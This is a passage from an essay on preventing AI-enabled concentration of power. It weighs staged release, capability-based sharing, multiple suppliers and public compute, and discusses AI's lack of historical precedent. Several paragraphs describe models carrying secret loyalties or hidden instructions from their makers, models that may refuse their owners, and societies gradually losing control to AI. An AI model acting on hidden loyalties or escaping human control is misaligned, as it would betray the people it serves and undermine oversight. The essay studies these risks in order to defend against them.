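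Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95 per year. A six-month window then succeeds about 52% of the time and a one-year window about 64%. No window can succeed more than 68% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. A longer window also keeps the developer in control of access for longer.

Forethought recommends different rules for different capabilities. It would make strategic advice widely available, because a politician with the only superhuman adviser could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. People who secure critical systems would get hacking capabilities first, under supervision. Employees and outside auditors would both have access to the AI research tools that could be used to build secret loyalties into AI systems. Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several government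 bodies would oversee them. This approach makes access less exclusive, with less risk of misuse than publishing everything, but it depends on overseers staying independent of the people they oversee.

Governments could also buy AI from several independent suppliers so that no one company's hidden loyalty would affect the whole army. Forethought points out that if all the suppliers used one project's AI to design their systems, that project could compromise every one of them. Having several suppliers also offers little protection against a government that can give them all the same order.

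Public compute most directly addresses the scarce complement. Stanger proposes a network of AI services governed by libraries and other local institutions. Each service would have a limit on its compute and face a vote on whether to renew it, and users could take their data and history to another provider. She estimates that 100 to 150 institutions could start the network for $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and that a full national system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The national system's annual cost would be up to about 2% of what the biggest cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

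If spending translated directly into compute, having a fiftieth of a rival's compute rather than a thousandth would raise the smaller side's chance of winning from 3% to 12% when m is 0.5, and from 0.1% to 2% when m is 1. These figures assume that the public institutions act together, which Stanger's local design would make difficult in a crisis. A government that pays for the computers could also withdraw the funding.

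| Proposal | What outsiders gain | Who could still cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Time to repair weaknesses, then the weights | The developer, until publication |
| Sharing by capability | Supervised use of some powerful abilities | The developer or the overseers |
| Several suppliers | A choice of models | Any supplier for its own model, or a government for all of them |
| Public compute | The means to run models | Whoever pays for the computers |

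Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested creating a standards body, based on the organisation through which Wall Street regulates itself, to test models before release. Stanger doubts that an industry can set up an effective overseer for itself. Facebook spent more than $200 million on an independent board to review its decisions about content, but Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's rules on speech in January 2025 without consulting the board. A testing body could make models safer without giving users any way to leave a supplier or challenge a government.

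Open release and public compute work better together than separately, since a public computer that runs only closed models leaves its users dependent on the models' suppliers. For the most dangerous capabilities, supervised sharing among several institutions seems safer than either publication or exclusive control.

### Where AI has no good precedent

Every earlier technology in this history needed people to operate it. Tanks and aircraft made revolt harder, but they needed drivers and pilots, and a government that bought thousands of them needed more trained people. AI could eventually do the work of the driver, the commander and the factory worker. The best historical argument for wide access is that rulers share power with people whose service they need, and that argument would then apply much less. There is no precedent for a government that can replace most of its soldiers and officials.

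Someone can own a copy of an AI model and run it on their own computer without fully controlling what it does, because the model may refuse their requests or follow instructions that its maker hid in it. Rifles worked equally well for whoever held them, including soldiers who mutinied and people who captured arsenals. Books and broadcasts could mislead people, but they couldn't act on someone else's behalf, as a model with hidden instructions can.

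AI could also shift the balance of power faster than muskets or cannon did. Māori tribes needed about a decade to catch up with Hongi Hika's muskets, and European engineers took much longer to develop an effective defence against cannon. If AI systems greatly accelerate the design of their successors, the holder of the best model might gain a decisive advantage before others can copy it. A model that became public six months later would then do little to help them.

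People could also give up control gradually, without a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegation that people can reverse from delegation that leaves them no realistic way to regain influence. Rulers who lost control of an army sometimes recovered it. Roman emperors could split up the legions, and Mahmud II could destroy the Janissaries, because other soldiers were willing to carry out the order. To regain control, a society that had handed its army, offices and power stations to AI would need people who could still run them without it.
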